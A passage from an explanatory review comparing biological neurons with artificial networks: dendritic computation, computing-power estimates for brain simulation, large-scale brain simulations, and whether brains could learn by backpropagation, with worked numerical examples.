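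At the recorded frequencies, the simple model captured at least half of the information in 674 of the tables, but in 324 of these its share fell below half when the combinations were equally common. Sampling noise doesn't explain this, because the same drop occurred in none of 13,480 tables simulated from neurons without interactions. Safaai and Sabatini had picked inputs that were often active together with the neuron, where they expected the effect to be large. When they picked inputs without regard to the neuron's output, the share still fell below half in 259 of 350 tables, so the selection did not create the effect. Neither figure is an estimate of how many hippocampal neurons combine inputs in this way. The effect was smaller in visual cortex, where the simple model's median share fell from 60 to 51 per cent for responses to natural images.

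Giving every combination equal frequency is a harsh test, because the combinations never occurred equally often in the recorded animals. Failing it doesn't make Lynn's models worse at predicting the hippocampus under the recording conditions, but it matters for predicting what the neuron would do in a new situation where a rare combination becomes common.

### How a coarse view makes a neuron look simple

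In *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?*, an October 2026 reply to Lynn, Dehghani argues that how simple a neuron appears depends on how finely an observer records it, much as the measured length of a coastline depends on the length of the ruler.

Dehghani's example is an imaginary neuron with six on-off inputs, three on each of two branches. Its baseline probability of firing is 6 per cent. Each branch adds 40 percentage points if all three of its inputs are active and nothing otherwise, so the probability is 86 per cent when all six inputs are active. All 64 input patterns are equally likely.

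The six inputs together provide 0.157 bits of information about whether the neuron fires. The inputs' individual effects account for 55 per cent of this, because each active input makes a complete group more likely. The other 45 per cent depends on combinations of inputs.

Now suppose the observer sees only the number of active inputs on each branch, capped at 2. Two and three active inputs then give the same reading. Three patterns have exactly two active inputs and one has all three, so a reading of 2 means a complete group only one time in four. On average, a reading of 2 therefore adds 10 percentage points to the probability of firing. The neuron appears to fire with a probability of 6, 16 or 26 per cent when neither, one or both branches read 2. This is close to what we would expect if the branches had separate effects, but it isn't an exact match because the logistic unit multiplies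 odds instead of adding probabilities.

Finally, suppose the observer sees only the average of the two branch numbers, as a stand-in for the voltage at the cell body:

| What the observer sees | Information available | Share captured by direct effects | Share of the neuron's total uncertainty explained by direct effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six inputs | 0.157 bits | 55.0% | 13.6% |
| Two branch readings | 0.029 bits | 96.1% | 4.3% |
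| One average | 0.024 bits | 100.0% | 3.7% |

The neuron works the same way in all three rows. The direct share rises because the coarser views lose information about combinations faster than they lose other information. The final figure has to be 100 per cent because a single variable has nothing to combine with.

But Lynn reported the share of total uncertainty (the last column), which falls in this example. Dehghani acknowledges this and says the example does not model Lynn's recordings. If the recorded cells already remove more than 90 per cent of the uncertainty, no unrecorded variable, including the voltage of any dendritic branch, can remove more than the remaining 10 per cent. This limit holds only for the same output, in the same time bins and under the same conditions.

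Even above 90 per cent, the neuron could still be combining its inputs. Suppose it fires when inputs 1 and 2 are active together, and a third recorded cell is active at exactly those moments. A simple unit with a large weight on the third cell would then predict the neuron perfectly. Safaai and Sabatini use this case to show that we cannot tell from the data alone whether the neuron depends on the third cell or combines the other two. Dehghani adds that the recorded cells are themselves the outputs of neurons that may have combined their own inputs.

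Lynn's result is good evidence that simple units can describe the activity of a recorded population, but weak evidence about what each neuron does with its synapses.

### Artificial networks with dendrites

If dendrites make a neuron more capable, adding them to artificial networks might improve performance. In *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning* (2024; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025), Chavlis and Poirazi used ordinary backpropagation to train networks of artificial neurons, each with several dendritic units feeding one cell body. This design is a version of the two-layer neuron that Poirazi proposed in 2003.

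In most versions, each dendrite received only 16 pixels of the image, which greatly reduces the number of weights. A network with 512 dendrites on 128 cell bodies that sorts images of 28 by 28 pixels into ten classes has about 10,600 weights and biases. A standard network with the same number of units, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, has about 469,000.

Chavlis and Poirazi compared the designs on small, widely used image sets. The table gives the best accuracy of each design, in per cent:

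| Image set | Standard network | Dendrites that each see a small patch | Dendrites that see every pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.0 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 89.3 | 90.3 | 90.2 |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 91.6 | 91.9 | 90.6 |
| EMNIST (letters and digits) | 83.4 | 83.2 | 84.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 49.1 | 57.0 | 60.1 |

The gains in accuracy are slight except on CIFAR-10, where both designs do badly. Convolutional networks, the usual choice for images, exceed 90 per cent on that set. Networks whose dendrites received only part of the image matched the best standard network while using 10 to 1,000 times fewer parameters. They also did better when trained on one class of clothing at a time, which tends to make networks forget earlier classes. The version with small patches reached 60 per cent accuracy, against 28 per cent for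 the standard network.

It is less clear that dendrites cause this advantage. A network in which each unit has few inputs is sparse, and sparse networks often need fewer parameters even without dendrites. Chavlis and Poirazi tested this using networks with randomly placed sparse connections. When these networks sampled the image in the same way as the dendritic networks, the dendritic networks' advantage shrank but did not vanish. Having fewer parameters also did not reduce the computation needed for training, because current software needs an extra step after each update to keep the missing connections at zero.

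The case for dendrites is stronger when they adjust each unit's response to suit the current task. *Avoiding Catastrophe* (2022) reports that a network with active dendrites of this kind learned several reinforcement-learning tasks at once and far outperformed a standard network with 500,000 more nonzero parameters. The network with dendrites also allowed only a small fraction of its units to be active at a time, so dendrites were not the only difference between the two networks.

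### Larger networks

*Memory-DD* (Yang, Li and colleagues, December 2025) still described large-scale comparisons of dendritic models with standard networks as insufficient. Its dendrite-inspired unit, which multiplies signals together, matched an LSTM on nine sets of time series with half as many parameters. All nine were far smaller than the problems large networks handle.

A bigger test followed in March 2026, with Poirazi among its co-authors. In *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added dendrites to ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, and trained it on ImageNet, a large set of photographs. They held the number of parameters constant, which meant using fewer neurons. For example, a layer of 8 simple units with 8 inputs each has 64 weights. A layer with 4 inputs and 4 neurons, each with four dendrites that receive all the inputs,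 also has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 weights, but half as many neurons.

The two kinds of network learned about equally well, as long as the dendritic one had at least a quarter as many neurons as the standard ResNet-18. This held after Wu and colleagues removed 85 per cent of the weights, and they report similar results for transformers and speech recognition. They conclude that the greater capacity found in earlier dendritic models probably came from sparse connections and the small size of the dendritic units. Their comparison is better controlled than Chavlis and Poirazi's, and it suggests that dendritic nonlinearity adds little once networks have the same number of weights.

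Wu and colleagues argue that the real benefit is reduced communication, because fewer neurons send fewer numbers from layer to layer. Moving a number takes far more energy than calculating with it. By one estimate they cite, fetching two 32-bit numbers from memory can take roughly 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. Brains also use a lot of energy for long-distance signalling, so dendrites may have evolved partly to save wiring.

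In *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology*, Safaai, Richards and colleagues (2026) gave dendritic and simple neurons the same number of input connections and trained them on CIFAR-10. Their results are consistent with this pattern. The dendritic neurons did better in small populations, but their advantage shrank as the population grew. With 64 neurons and 1,200 connections each, dendrites that simply added their inputs kept a small advantage, while those with shunting inhibition, which divides instead of subtracting, no longer had a clear one. Longer chains of dendritic segments did not help on clean images, but they did help neurons with shunting inhibition on noisy images.

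These results suggest that a network can often make up for simple units by having more of them. Artificial networks usually lose little accuracy this way. In a brain, every extra neuron needs space, energy and an axon, so evolution may have favored more capable neurons instead.

### An experiment that could decide

Artificial networks cannot show which choice the brain made. Safaai and Sabatini say that finding out will require recording a neuron together with all of its inputs, which nobody has done in a living animal at the necessary scale. Dehghani proposes predicting the same output with and without finer variables, such as the voltages of individual branches, and measuring how much they improve the prediction. The experimenter would then change the conditions, for instance by inhibiting one branch or changing which inputs arrive close together, and check whether the simple model still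 works.

Safaai and Sabatini supply a suitable measure. For two inputs A and B, it is

Δ = L(both) − L(A only) − L(B only) + L(neither)

where L is the logarithm of the odds that the neuron fires. If each input multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, Δ is zero, however often each combination occurs. In their selected hippocampal tables, the largest Δ for any pair of inputs had a median size of 2.44, against 0.44 for simulated neurons without interactions. That means the odds were wrong by a factor of about 11. However, an interaction between recorded cells could arise elsewhere in the network, so it does not show that the neuron's dendrites are responsible.

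To trace it to the dendrites, an experimenter could repeat in an awake animal what Polsky, Mel and Schiller did in brain slices, and activate the synapses directly. The experimenter would stimulate two inputs separately and then together, while the neuron receives its normal background input, and count the neuron's spikes. Some pairs of inputs would be close together on one branch and others on different branches. If Δ stays near zero for both kinds of pair, the simple unit is a good description of the neuron as well as of the recorded population. If Δ is large only for neighbours on one branch, the dendrites are changing the signal that the neuron sends to the rest of the network.

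## The computing power that brain simulation needs

Simulating one millisecond of a neuron's activity takes a few arithmetic operations if the model gives the neuron a single voltage, and hundreds of thousands if it divides the neuron into hundreds of compartments. Nobody knows how much of this detail a brain simulation needs, so published estimates for the human brain range from about 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation is one addition, multiplication or similar step on a pair of numbers.

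### Operations per neuron

The usual starting point is a 2004 paper by Eugene Izhikevich, who counted the operations that different models need to simulate one millisecond of a neuron's activity. The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron needed 5, Izhikevich's own two-equation model 13, and the Hodgkin-Huxley model 1,200.

The figure of 13 is the number of operations in one time step of 1 ms. Eight update the voltage, four update the recovery current, and one tests for a spike. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations need steps of about 0.1 ms to follow the rapid rise of a spike. Each step takes about 120 operations, many of them for the exponentials in the channel-gate formulas, so simulating 1 ms takes about 1,200.

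This comparison uses steps ten times longer for the Izhikevich model than for the Hodgkin-Huxley model. With steps of 0.1 ms, the Izhikevich model needs 130 operations per millisecond. In 2014 Michael Skocik and Lyle Long worked out how short each model's steps must be for accurate results, and concluded that the two models need about the same amount of computation. Sergio Valadez-Godínez and colleagues later found that the Izhikevich model needs more. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore give ranges: 4 to 40 operations per millisecond for integrate-and-fire, from about 10 to thousands for Izhikevich, and from a few hundred to well over 1,000 for Hodgkin-Huxley.

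### From one neuron to 86 billion

A Hodgkin-Huxley neuron with one compartment needs 1,200 operations per millisecond, or 1.2 million FLOP/s. Multiplying by 86 billion neurons gives about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, without synapses or further compartments. The table gives the same calculation for other neuron models.

| Description of each neuron | Operations per neuron per ms | FLOP/s for 86 billion neurons |
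|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire, 1 ms steps | 5 | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Izhikevich, 1 ms steps | 13 | 1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Izhikevich, 0.1 ms steps | 130 | 1 × 10¹⁶ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, 1 compartment | 1,200 | 1 × 10¹⁷ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, 5 compartments | 6,000 | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, 200 compartments | 240,000 | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| Surrogate network, 8,100 parameters | about 8,100 | 7 × 10¹⁷ |
| Surrogate network, 10 million parameters | about 10 million | 9 × 10²⁰ |

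The two surrogates are the branched ELM neuron and the convolutional network that copy a simulated layer 5 cell. Their rows in the table are rough estimates because they assume one operation per parameter per millisecond. The branched ELM neuron needs about a third as many operations as the plain version, which has 53,000 parameters. That suggests about 18,000 operations per millisecond for each neuron and 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for the brain. The convolutional network's figure is probably too high, since most of its inputs are zero at any moment and software could skip them.

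The two surrogates copy the same cell about equally well, but the estimates of the brain's computing needs based on them differ several hundredfold. A surrogate's size is therefore a poor guide to those needs. Applying either one to all 86 billion neurons also makes little sense, because most of them are granule cells in the cerebellum, which are tiny and have a few short dendrites.

Simulating synapses can take more computation than simulating neurons. If a simulation updates 100 trillion synapses every 0.1 ms, it makes 10¹⁸ updates per second, which takes ten times as much computation as all the single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons. If it updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, and neurons fire once a second on average, it makes only 10¹⁴ updates per second. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this event-driven approach cuts the total by several orders of magnitude. The reduction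 is smaller when many neurons fire at once, and it doesn't apply to Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, whose voltages change all the time.

### Estimates for reproducing a brain

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap estimated that simulating a brain would take 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s, depending on the level of detail. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists their figures for the three levels that participants in their workshop thought most plausible. A network of spiking neurons would need 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Adding ion channel states and ion concentrations would raise this to 10²², and adding metabolic chemistry would raise it to 10²⁵.

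In the hardware chapter of their 2025 report, Zanichelli and colleagues consider two scenarios. The simpler one uses integrate-and-fire neurons, with synapses whose current rises and fades after each spike. The other uses Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with five compartments, and synapses that temporarily weaken or strengthen with use. They conclude that a worm or fly brain would fit on a single modern GPU, the type of chip that trains and runs most AI systems. A mouse brain would need a small cluster of GPUs, and a human brain would need a cluster about the size of the largest ones AI companies use.

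Zanichelli and colleagues stress that the five-compartment scenario is not an upper limit. It leaves out neuromodulators and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Neither scenario includes long-term changes in synapses, so neither simulated brain could form a new memory.

Some published estimates contain simpler problems. Collins (2019), in *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"*, estimated that simulating a fruit fly's brain with Hodgkin-Huxley neurons takes 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Collins multiplied the number of neurons by 1,000 synapses each, by 10 spikes per second, and by the 1.2 million FLOP/s needed to simulate one neuron. But that last figure is already a rate per second, so it does not need multiplying by the number of spikes the neuron receives. Multiplying the fly's 135,000 neurons by 1.2 million gives about 1.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s per compartment, which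 is over 7,000 times less.

### Estimates for matching a brain's abilities

A computer might match a brain's abilities without reproducing how the brain works. For example, simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator would take a huge number of operations to add two numbers, but a computer can add them directly in one operation. Estimates of the computing power needed to reproduce a brain are therefore a poor guide to the minimum needed to match its abilities.

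The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith studied this second target for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know when AI systems might match people. He used four methods and consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020).

The mechanistic method estimates the computing power needed to model the brain's workings in enough detail that the model could perform the same tasks. Spikes cross the brain's synapses perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ times a second. If modelling each crossing takes 1 to 100 operations, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith found this range plausible and gave this method the most weight.

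The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, such as the retina or part of the visual cortex, and scales up the computing power the computer uses to estimate what the whole brain would need. An image classifier called ResNet-152 uses about 10¹⁰ operations per image. If classifying ten images a second were 1 per cent of the brain's work, the whole brain would need about 10¹³ FLOP/s. But nobody knows the right percentage, and the visual cortex does much more than classify images.

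The limit method uses physics to set an upper bound on the brain's computation. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If each operation erases at least one bit, this is also the maximum number of operations per second. Carlsmith thought the computing power actually required was unlikely to exceed this sort of bound, but did not consider the argument conclusive.

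The communication method estimates the brain's computing power from how much information it moves around. Carlsmith discussed this method only briefly. AI Impacts applied it using a measure of how fast a computer can follow links in a large network, and estimated that the brain follows 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ links per second. In the supercomputers it examined, that speed would correspond to roughly 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The conversion assumes that brains balance communication and arithmetic as supercomputers do, which AI Impacts had not investigated.

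Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. Both judgements assume that the right software is available and that memory and communication do not limit performance.

One Nvidia H100, a GPU from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which are accurate to about three digits. That matches Carlsmith's central figure, so computing power on this scale is now cheap. Training a network takes far more computation than running it once. By figures that Carlsmith cites, training ResNet-152 took about 10¹⁹ operations, a billion times as many as classifying one image.

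### Memory and communication

Storing one four-byte number for each of the brain's synapses takes 400 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 5,000 H100s. According to the table above, one H100 can do enough arithmetic to update 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons once every millisecond.

In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) put 225,000 simple neurons on each GPU, with 11,250 incoming connections per neuron, or about 2.5 billion connections per GPU. The neurons fired about eight times a second. At steps of 0.1 ms, updating the neurons in real time takes about 10¹⁰ operations per second, and delivering the spikes takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ more if each delivery takes one operation. Together, these are well under 1 per cent of the GPU's peak speed. The team found that the connections took up most of the memory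 at large scales, and they describe sending spikes between machines as the main bottleneck for networks of point neurons.

Spikes are hard to send efficiently because each message is tiny and has to go to many places. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, measured this in a simulation with as many neurons as a human brain. They split the simulation among about 295,000 parallel processes, each of which sent spikes to about 19,000 others on average, in messages of about 357 bytes. Supercomputer networks reach full speed only with packets of several thousand bytes, so messages this small would use about 4 per cent of the available capacity.

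Feng and colleagues bundled messages going in the same direction. They also took advantage of the time spikes take to travel along an axon. In their model this delay averaged about 76 time steps, so the computer could send spikes while doing other work.

One brain simulation saved memory by not storing most synapses. Each time a neuron fires, a random-number generator recreates its connections from the same starting number, so they are always the same. In a test on a small part of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22 per cent of the original. But the method works only if the connections are random and never change, so it could not store a real brain's wiring diagram or anything that the simulated brain learned.

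Faster processors alone will not remove these limits. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years peak arithmetic speed has tripled, while memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over ten years, arithmetic becomes 243 times faster, memory 10 times and links 5 times. Neuromorphic computers, which are built to imitate some features of nervous systems, move less data because they compute mainly when spikes occur. The largest that Zanichelli and colleagues mention, Intel's Hala Point, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses.

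### What researchers have simulated

The fruit fly is the most complex animal for which researchers have simulated a whole brain using its measured wiring. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems demonstrated a model with 139,255 integrate-and-fire neurons and about 50 million synapses, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), an article on an investor's website. The model controls a simulated body that walks, turns and grooms its antennae, but it cannot form memories because its synapses never change. An earlier model, Flysim, had just over 20,000 neurons, with connections estimated from the neurons' shapes and positions. According to Collins, its activity was more stable and more varied than that of a version with random connections.

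Simulations of mammalian brains use many more neurons but know far less about the connections between them:

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque visual areas (Golosio, 2025) | 4.1 million | 24 billion | one compartment | 32 GPUs |
| Mouse cortex (Kuriyama, 2025) | 9 million | 26 billion | hundreds of compartments | 145,728 Fugaku nodes |
| Random network (Golosio, 2025) | 230 million | 2.6 trillion | one compartment | 1,024 GPUs |
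| Human brain scale (Lu, 2024) | 86 billion | 48 trillion | one compartment | 14,012 GPUs |
| Human brain scale (Feng, 2026) | 86 billion | 100 trillion | one compartment | 18,432 LineShine nodes |

The mouse simulation is the most detailed. Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues ran it on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that performs 442 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on a standard test. The Allen Institute in Seattle, which supplied the biological data, says the model covers 86 connected brain regions. Fugaku took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. Anton Arkhipov, an Allen Institute researcher, told GeekWire (2025) that simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time.

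Even this model leaves out much of what dendrites do. Neulite, the project behind the simulation software, describes the neurons as "perisomatic" models, in which only the cell body and the region next to it have voltage-dependent channels and the dendrites are passive. So although the simulation has hundreds of compartments per cell, it lacks the calcium spikes that couple the two ends of a layer 5 neuron. It also has no plasticity or neuromodulators and only a rough version of sensory input. Arkhipov also told GeekWire that a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, would probably fit on Fugaku, but cautioned that being able to run a model this large does not make it realistic.

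The human-scale simulations are simpler. Feng and colleagues used MRI scans to estimate how many neurons each small region contains and how strongly the regions connect, but chose the individual connections at random. They left out plasticity because they judged that there was too little evidence to set its rules across a whole brain. The fly model is about 600,000 times smaller, but it is closer to an emulation because it uses the wiring of an actual brain. RIKEN, the Japanese research institute that operates Fugaku, also describes simulating 86 billion neurons on it.

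The achieved speeds confirm that arithmetic is not the main constraint. Feng and colleagues sustained 24.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about 1 per cent of the theoretical peak of the nodes they used. The mouse simulation reached an estimated 7.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, less than 2 per cent of Fugaku's speed on the standard test.

### Twenty watts

The human brain uses about 20 watts, and an H100 GPU uses up to 700. Fugaku draws roughly 30 megawatts and used about a billion joules to simulate one second of mouse cortex, while a mouse's entire brain uses well under one joule per second. People often cite comparisons like these to show that brains are far more efficient than computers.

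Simulating a brain puts a computer at a disadvantage because it has to imitate a different kind of machine. A brain is at just as much of a disadvantage when it does arithmetic. If a person takes a minute to multiply two long numbers, their brain uses about 1,200 joules. An H100 GPU can do about 10¹⁵ multiplications with 700 joules, although with fewer digits.

Comparing operations per joule avoids this problem but requires an estimate of how many operations the brain performs. An H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule. If the brain's work is equivalent to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the brain is about 35 times more efficient. Carlsmith's mechanistic range runs from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. At the top of that range the brain is 3,500 times more efficient, and at the bottom the H100 is nearly three times more efficient.

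It is also hard to compare the energy used for learning, because it is unclear what to include. A brain running at 20 watts for 20 years uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours. David Patterson and colleagues estimated in 2021 that training the language model GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours, over 350 times as much. However, one trained model can serve millions of people, whereas each person has to learn separately. A child also starts with a brain that evolution has shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and nobody has a good way to include that in the comparison.

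## How connections are arranged and how they change with learning

Most connections in the largest brain simulations are chosen at random and then stay fixed. In a living brain, connections follow patterns, and experience keeps changing them. Artificial networks also learn by changing their connections, but they use backpropagation, an algorithm that many neuroscientists have thought no brain could carry out.

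### Wiring in the cortex and in artificial networks

In an artificial network, one unit can excite some of its targets and inhibit others, and training can turn a positive weight into a negative one. A cortical neuron almost always either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them. Roughly four in five cortical neurons are excitatory, and most of the inhibitory ones connect only to cells nearby. Brains also have many more types of cell. A typical artificial network has one or two kinds of unit, whereas a team led by the Allen Institute in 2023 sorted about four million cells from mouse brains by the genes they were using and found more than 5,300 clusters, some of them glia.

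A fully connected feedforward network has no backward or sideways connections. The cortex is much more sparsely connected and has many loops. In 2005 Sen Song, Dmitri Chklovskii and colleagues analysed recordings from 4,025 pairs of neighbouring layer 5 pyramidal cells in slices of rat visual cortex. Of the 8,050 possible connections, they found 931, or 11.6 per cent. Random wiring at that rate would have connected about 54 pairs in both directions, but they found 218.

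Distant areas also connect in both directions. In 2014 Nikola Markov, Henry Kennedy and colleagues reported that about two thirds of the possible connections between 29 areas of the macaque cortex exist. In *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (2026), Max, Jaras and colleagues built such measurements into a model of learning. They stress that the visual areas form only a loose hierarchy, because areas that are not neighbours in it also exchange signals. Neuromodulators such as dopamine add an influence that does not follow point-to-point wiring.

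The transformer has a kind of connection with no agreed counterpart in the brain. Its attention operation computes three lists of numbers for each word in a text: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one word's query with another word's key gives a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2 and 0, for example, become weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The word receives the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. The network recomputes these weights for every input, while the trained weights that produce the queries, keys and values stay fixed.

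In *The Giant Hippocampus*, Seol (2026), an independent researcher, calls the uniform design of transformers a structural error. GPT-3 stacks 96 blocks of the same form, and engineers use much the same block for text, pictures and sound. In the cortex, by contrast, the primary visual area has a dense layer 4, while areas that detect motion have thick layers 5 and 6. This anatomical difference is real, but the success of transformers with all three kinds of data counts against Seol's claim.

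### Backpropagation in a two-layer network

A small example network has two inputs, two hidden ReLU units called H1 and H2, one output unit that just adds up what it receives, and no biases. The inputs are 1 and 2, and the correct output is 1.0.

In the forward pass, H1 has weights of 0.5 and 0.25, so its activity is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.0. H2 has weights of −0.5 and 1.0, so its activity is 1.5. The output weights are 0.8 for H1 and −0.4 for H2, so the network returns 0.8 × 1.0 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.2. The error is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8.

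The backward pass gives each hidden unit an error term, which is the output error multiplied by the weight connecting the unit to the output. H1 gets 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so more activity in H1 would have reduced the error. H2 gets −0.4 × 0.8 = −0.32, so less activity in H2 would have reduced it. If the next layer has several units, the algorithm multiplies each one's error term by the corresponding weight and adds the results. It also multiplies the total by the slope of the hidden unit's nonlinear function, which for ReLU is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is silent.

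Each weight then changes by

Δw = η × (activity of the sending unit) × (error term of the receiving unit)

where η is the learning rate, here 0.1.

| Connection | Sender's activity | Receiver's error term | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to H1 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.5 | 0.564 |
| Input 2 to H1 | 2 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.378 |
| Input 1 to H2 | 1 | −0.32 | −0.5 | −0.532 |
| Input 2 to H2 | 2 | −0.32 | 1.0 | 0.936 |
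| H1 to output | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.88 |
| H2 to output | 1.5 | 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.28 |

With the new weights the network returns 0.79, and the error has fallen from 0.8 to 0.21.

Backpropagation is popular because it needs relatively little computation. An engineer could instead nudge each weight in turn and see whether the answer improved, but that takes one forward pass per weight, so six here and a billion in a network with a billion weights. Backpropagation finds the effect of every weight in a single backward pass, which takes about as much computation as one or two forward passes.

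### Why brains seemed unable to do this

Francis Crick, who had turned to neuroscience after his work on the structure of DNA, was an early critic. In *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989), he described most of the new networks as "unrealistic in important respects".

One objection is that H2 needs the −0.4 in the backward pass to compute its own error term, but that number is the strength of a synapse at the far end of H2's axon. Stephen Grossberg named this the weight transport problem. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) recount in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* that Crick noted the algorithm seemed to need rapid signals back along the axon from every synapse. Chemical signals do travel that way, but they are orders of magnitude slower than neural activity.

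A separate set of return connections could carry the errors instead, but their strengths would have to match the forward weights throughout learning. In the rat recordings, only 47 per cent of the connections had a return connection of any strength. Those connections were between neighbouring cells, and nobody has comparable figures for pairs of cells in different areas.

Errors also have signs. H2's error term is −0.32, but a neuron cannot fire a negative number of times.

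Timing is another difficulty. In an artificial network, the update for a weight into H1 uses H1's activity from the forward pass, and the errors flow back without changing that activity. In the cortex, new input keeps arriving and feedback changes how cells fire, so a brain that copied the algorithm directly would have to alternate between using its connections and correcting them.

*Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2019) describes the lack of locality as historically the major criticism of backpropagation as a model of learning in the brain. A synapse responds to the activity of the two cells it joins, the voltage around it and the chemicals nearby. The change in the weight from input 1 to H1, however, depends on an error at the output, on the far side of another synapse. The paper gives the example of a child who misnames a letter. The fault may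 lie in visual, associative or speech areas, and the information available at any single synapse is not enough to identify which. Neuroscientists call this the credit assignment problem.

Whittington and Bogacz also point out that spikes are all-or-none, so it is unclear what slope backpropagation should use. Engineers who train spiking networks avoid this problem by replacing the spike with a smooth curve in the backward pass. This makes training work but doesn't help explain the brain.

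### What experiments show about synapses

Hebb proposed that a synapse strengthens when the sending cell helps to fire the receiving cell. The simplest formula for this rule is Δw = η × (sender's activity) × (receiver's activity). In the example, the rule would raise the weight from H2 to the output by 0.1 × 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.03, whether the answer was right or wrong.

Direct evidence came in 1973, when Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo stimulated a pathway into the hippocampus of anaesthetised rabbits with short trains of rapid pulses. Afterwards, the responses to single pulses stayed larger for hours, an effect called long-term potentiation. At many synapses, NMDA receptors can detect the joint activity that Hebb's rule requires, because they need both glutamate from the first cell and depolarisation in the second to open. The calcium that enters through them starts the chemical changes that strengthen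 the synapse.

In 1998 Guo-qiang Bi and Mu-ming Poo showed that the order of spikes matters. They paired spikes in connected hippocampal neurons in a dish, 60 times at one pair a second. The synapse strengthened if the sending cell fired up to about 20 ms before the receiving cell, and weakened if it fired up to about 20 ms after. Modellers usually write this spike-timing-dependent plasticity as

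Δw = A e^(−Δt/20) if the sender fires first, and −A e^(−Δt/20) if it fires second

where Δt is the gap in milliseconds and A is the largest possible change. A gap of 10 ms gives 61 per cent of that change, and a gap of 60 ms gives 5 per cent.

It is less clear how far this rule describes a living brain. According to *Synaptic Plasticity Is Predicted by Spatiotemporal Firing Rate Patterns* (2022), the evidence for stable changes in synapses comes mainly from slices of brain tissue in which experimenters repeated precise patterns, whereas neurons in a behaving animal fire very irregularly. In 2020 Yanis Inglebert, Dominique Debanne and colleagues found that the classic timing rule depends on how much calcium surrounds the cells. Slice experiments usually use more calcium than a living brain contains. At realistic levels, pairs of single spikes no longer strengthened the synapses, though bursts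 or faster firing did.

A different rule operates in area CA1 of the hippocampus, where many cells fire only when an animal is in a particular place. In 2017 Katie Bittner, Jeffrey Magee and colleagues reported that a single long calcium plateau in a CA1 cell's dendrites could make the cell start firing in one particular place. In this process, called behavioural-timescale plasticity, the plateau strengthens synapses that were active within a few seconds of it. *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens* (2023) describes the plateau as an instructive signal that occurs, for instance, when an animal explores a new environment.

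The two rules link events over very different timescales. A mouse running at 25 centimetres a second covers half a centimetre in 20 milliseconds and 50 centimetres in two seconds. Behavioural-timescale plasticity can therefore connect a cell to the whole approach to a place after a single run. It strengthens inputs that came before the plateau and inputs that came after it, but by different amounts, so the cell may start to fire before the mouse reaches the place. Unlike Hebb's rule, it does not require the synapse to cause a spike.

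The cerebellum has the best-known candidate for an error signal. Each of its Purkinje cells receives roughly 100,000 weak inputs and one very strong one, the climbing fibre. On the standard account, the climbing fibre fires when a movement goes wrong, and the weak synapses active at about that time become weaker. The details are disputed. *Climbing Fibers Provide Graded Error Signals in Cerebellar Learning* (2019) discusses a proposed rule in which weakening also requires a spontaneous disturbance beforehand, which recordings from eye-movement experiments do not support. Even if the standard account is right, most of this learning happens in a single layer of synapses close to the output, so the error does not have to pass back through many layers.

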